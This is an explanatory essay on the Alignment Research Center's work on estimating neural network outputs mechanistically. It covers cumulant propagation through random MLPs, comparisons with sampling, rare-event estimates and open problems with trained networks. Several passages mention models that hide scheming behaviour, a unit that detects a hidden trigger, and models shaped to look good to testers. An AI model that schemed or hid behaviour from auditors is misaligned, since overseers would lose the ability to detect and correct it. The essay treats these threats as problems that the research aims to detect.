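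The same caution gives a terrible estimate for a network that always outputs 1. If the starting assumption is an average of 0, the estimate after 100 runs is only 100/2^n. The explanation π has to include the reason the output is constant.

The explanation π might also record that two parts of a computation share an input. For example, the circuit "(a and b) and (b and c)" is true for one input in eight. Treating the two brackets as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is too low because both brackets use b. Recording the shared input in π corrects the error.

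Some facts about a network have no deeper explanation. Suppose only the first ten of a circuit's 100 input bits affect its output, and about 49% of their 1,024 settings happen to make it true. The circuit is then true for about 49% of all inputs instead of the expected 50%. π needs to identify only which bits matter, and G can then check all 1,024 settings. A sampler would need around 10,000 draws to detect the difference.

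This first version has a loophole, because π could simply state the average. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and fixes π before drawing c at random. The second condition becomes

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M_θ(c, x)

With a 100-bit context there are about 10^30 averages to know, far too many to list in π.

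An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A further version of the conjecture, "train and explain", is that for any training program there is a second program that follows the training and builds the explanation π in a similar amount of time. If both programs took equally long, training and explaining a network would take twice as much computing time as training it alone.

### Whether beating sampling measures understanding

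ARC treats sampling as a benchmark because it requires no understanding of the network. If G does worse than sampling even with π, π must have left out some of the structure. Hilton has presented the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs. Researchers would then measure error and computing time instead of judging whether an explanation is convincing.

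However, a method can beat sampling in a single comparison without any understanding of the network. For an event with a probability of one in a million, always guessing zero has a squared error of 10^−12, while a thousand random draws have an expected squared error of 10^−9. The principle excludes this guess by requiring success for every ε, since sampling becomes more accurate than the guess after about a million draws.

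Another objection is that samplers can also exploit structure, as importance sampling does. But the principle is meant to cover every architecture, including sampling programs. If we treat the whole program as the network and its random bits as the input, the principle implies that a mechanistic method can match the program's accuracy in a similar amount of time. This answers the objection if the principle is true, but it also makes the principle a much stronger claim.

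ARC expects that the explanation π may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, so it is also unclear what anyone would learn from it. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026), a reader asked what such an explanation of a chess program would offer. Paul Christiano, who wrote the post when he became ARC's executive director, replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games, and help find positions where the program fails. The predicted chance of winning would fall in games where the program wasn't trying to win, though the explanation would never include a statement that it wasn't trying.

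The principle measures the ability to answer quantitative questions, which is narrower than what most people mean by understanding, and someone has to choose the questions. Another reader objected that whether an AI does what people want depends on their intentions and circumstances, which aren't facts about the model's computation. This is a fair point about the method's limits. An estimator can calculate the average of a score, but people have to supply the score, just as they supply the right answers when they measure accuracy. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

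*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the problem of which facts to include in an explanation of limited size when a model may hide its behaviour. The explanation would have to cover any scheming by the model, even if the scheming had no effect on performance in training, while leaving out countless other facts that also had no effect. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's answers to most such questions had become much clearer and bolder, though not necessarily more comforting.

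The other problem is that weights can be scrambled. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be rewritten so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. ARC proposes watching the training process and recording structure as it forms. This may work for a network trained in the open, but it doesn't help an auditor who receives only the finished weights.

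### Carrying cumulants through a network

Wu and colleagues work with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. The function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. Every layer has n units, and the weights are random, with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so averages over them don't give equal weight to every possible image.

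The task is to estimate from the weights of one particular network its average output over all inputs. Theorists more often study how outputs vary across many random networks.

Cumulant propagation uses a list of cumulants to describe how the values in each layer are distributed over all inputs, and updates that list from one layer to the next. The first cumulant of a quantity X is its mean, κ[X]. The second cumulant of X and Y, κ[X, Y], is their covariance, or the variance if X and Y are the same. The third cumulant of X, κ[X, X, X], is the average of (X − mean)³ and measures how lopsided the distribution is.

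One rule defines cumulants of every order. Split the factors of a product into groups in every possible way, multiply the cumulants of the groups, and add up the results. The total must equal the average of the product. For two and three factors, this gives

average of XY = κ[X]κ[Y] + κ[X, Y]

average of XYZ = κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z] + κ[X]κ[Y, Z] + κ[Y]κ[X, Z] + κ[Z]κ[X, Y] + κ[X, Y, Z]

All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its sum is close to normal and a few cumulants describe it well.

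Multiplying by weights is the easy step, because exact formulas exist. If each Zᵢ is the sum of WᵢₐXₐ over a, then

κ[Zᵢ, Zⱼ] = Σ WᵢₐWⱼᵦ κ[Xₐ, Xᵦ], summed over a and b

Consider a unit with two incoming values. Their means are 2 and 3, their variances are 1 and 2, their covariance is 0.5, and the unit's weights are 2 and −1. The weighted sum Z has

mean μ = 2 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 1

variance σ² = 2² × 1 + (−1)² × 2 + 2 × 2 × (−1) × 0.5 = 4

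ReLU is harder, because its effect on the mean depends on the whole distribution of Z. The method treats Z as normal, with μ = 1 and σ = 2. Write Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below μ/σ = 0.5, which is 0.6915, and φ for its density there, which is 0.3521. Then

average of ReLU(Z) = μΦ + σφ = 1.3956

average of ReLU(Z)² = (μ² + σ²)Φ + μσφ = 4.1614

variance of ReLU(Z) = 4.1614 − 1.3956² = 2.214

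ReLU therefore raises the mean from 1 to about 1.40 and lowers the variance from 4 to about 2.21. These numbers go into the next layer's weighted sums.

The next layer also needs the covariances between units. For these, Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a normal distribution. The first three Hermite polynomials are 1, u and u² − 1, where u = (z − μ)/σ. For this unit, the expansion begins

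ReLU(z) = 1.396 + 0.691(z − 1) + 0.088((z − 1)² − 4) + …

In general, the k-th coefficient is

aₖ = (average of ReLU(Z) × Heₖ((Z − μ)/σ)) / σᵏ

where Heₖ is the k-th Hermite polynomial, and the expansion divides aₖ by k!. Here a₁ = 0.691 and a₂ = 0.176. If two units have coefficients aₖ and bₖ and their sums have covariance C, the covariance after ReLU is

a₁b₁C + a₂b₂C²/2 + a₃b₃C³/6 + …

Suppose a second unit has the same mean and variance as the first, and C is 0.4. The first term is then 0.191 and the second is 0.002, so keeping only the first term introduces little error.

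The same shortcut fails for a unit's own variance. Putting C = 4 into the first term gives 1.91, 14% below the exact 2.21. In a wide network, covariances between different units are typically around 1/√n, but variances don't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately, as in the example. When they removed this step and a related correction, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

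### Results on random networks

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. With K = 1, the program tracks the means and one average variance, which takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice. With K = 2, it tracks every covariance, which takes about as much computation as 900 runs at a width of 256. Higher orders also describe departures from the normal distribution.

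Wu and colleagues find that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. For a fixed depth, they prove that their best version reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling as the width grows. The proof assumes a polynomial activation function. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so unlike exact counting, it doesn't bound the error for any one network.

The method was tested on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion random inputs per network to find the true averages. With four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. With two hidden layers, it won by a factor of around 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sample points more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about ten.

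The method's error appears to grow with depth as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, so with K = 3, doubling the depth makes the error eight times larger. Sampling error does not grow this way. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when K was 4. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can even increase the error.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, the current program often does worse than sampling, although it does better for networks with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to an inefficient implementation, which seems plausible because a small share of the operations takes most of the time.

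The rare-event test replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. With K = 3, the method used about as much computation as N = 5,695 random draws. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about two in a million. At that probability, sampling with N draws would nearly always return an estimate of zero.

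The third cumulant matters a lot here. A standard normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. If the distribution also has a small third cumulant of 0.1, the first correction adds

0.1 × (3² − 1) × 0.00443 / 6 = 0.00059

where 0.00443 is the normal density at 3. The probability rises by 44%. Fitting only a mean and variance, like the bell-curve version of activation extrapolation in the previous section, misses this correction. Estimating the third cumulant by sampling helped, but calculating it from the weights worked better.

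The method continued to outperform the others until probabilities fell to about two in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times below 1/N. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero. A probability that small corresponds to an entropy about 18 units below the total. This range is useful for estimating moderately rare failures, but it is tiny compared with the thousands of units that an MNIST histogram can span.

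### Trained networks

These results are all for networks with random weights, which do nothing useful. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes them as part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training, but nobody has worked out how to do that.

But training can make particular high-order cumulants important. An extreme example is the unit from an earlier section that detects a hidden trigger by adding up 16 switches. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as that sum gives the trigger a probability of about e^−1800, while the true probability is 256^−16, or about e^−89. Knowing that the unit requires 16 independent matches is enough to calculate the true probability, but the program would need a way to find that short explanation.

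In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. The proposed explanation lists coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. Calculating the average from these coefficients requires summing an infinite series, and ARC was still looking for an efficient way to do this. *A Mike's-Eye View* later acknowledged that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure.

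Even tiny trained networks are still difficult to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, and Christiano wrote in 2026 that explaining them would be "a huge milestone". A reader replied that a private tool could already calculate their accuracy from the weights. For a model with 432 parameters, the tool's answer matched a sampling estimate to six decimal places. Independent samples would need over 100 billion draws to agree that closely, so both figures probably came from the same inputs. If so, the tool was explaining results on a sample rather than predicting the average without one.

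Public work since May 2026 has mostly continued to focus on random networks. That month, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve the estimates, starting with networks that had eight hidden layers of width 256. The final phase used 16 layers of width 1,024, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, and closed to submissions on 17 October. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined a form of covariance propagation, weighted 75%, with random sampling, weighted 25%, and reported a 25% improvement over its baseline. At that depth, sampling still added information that this entry's calculation from the weights missed.

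Real inputs add another problem, because no formula describes the messages that people send to a chatbot. ARC proposes to learn the input distribution from examples and analyse only the model mechanistically. It argues that training may have shaped the model, but not the world, to look good to testers. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include handling models trained on real-world data, before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.
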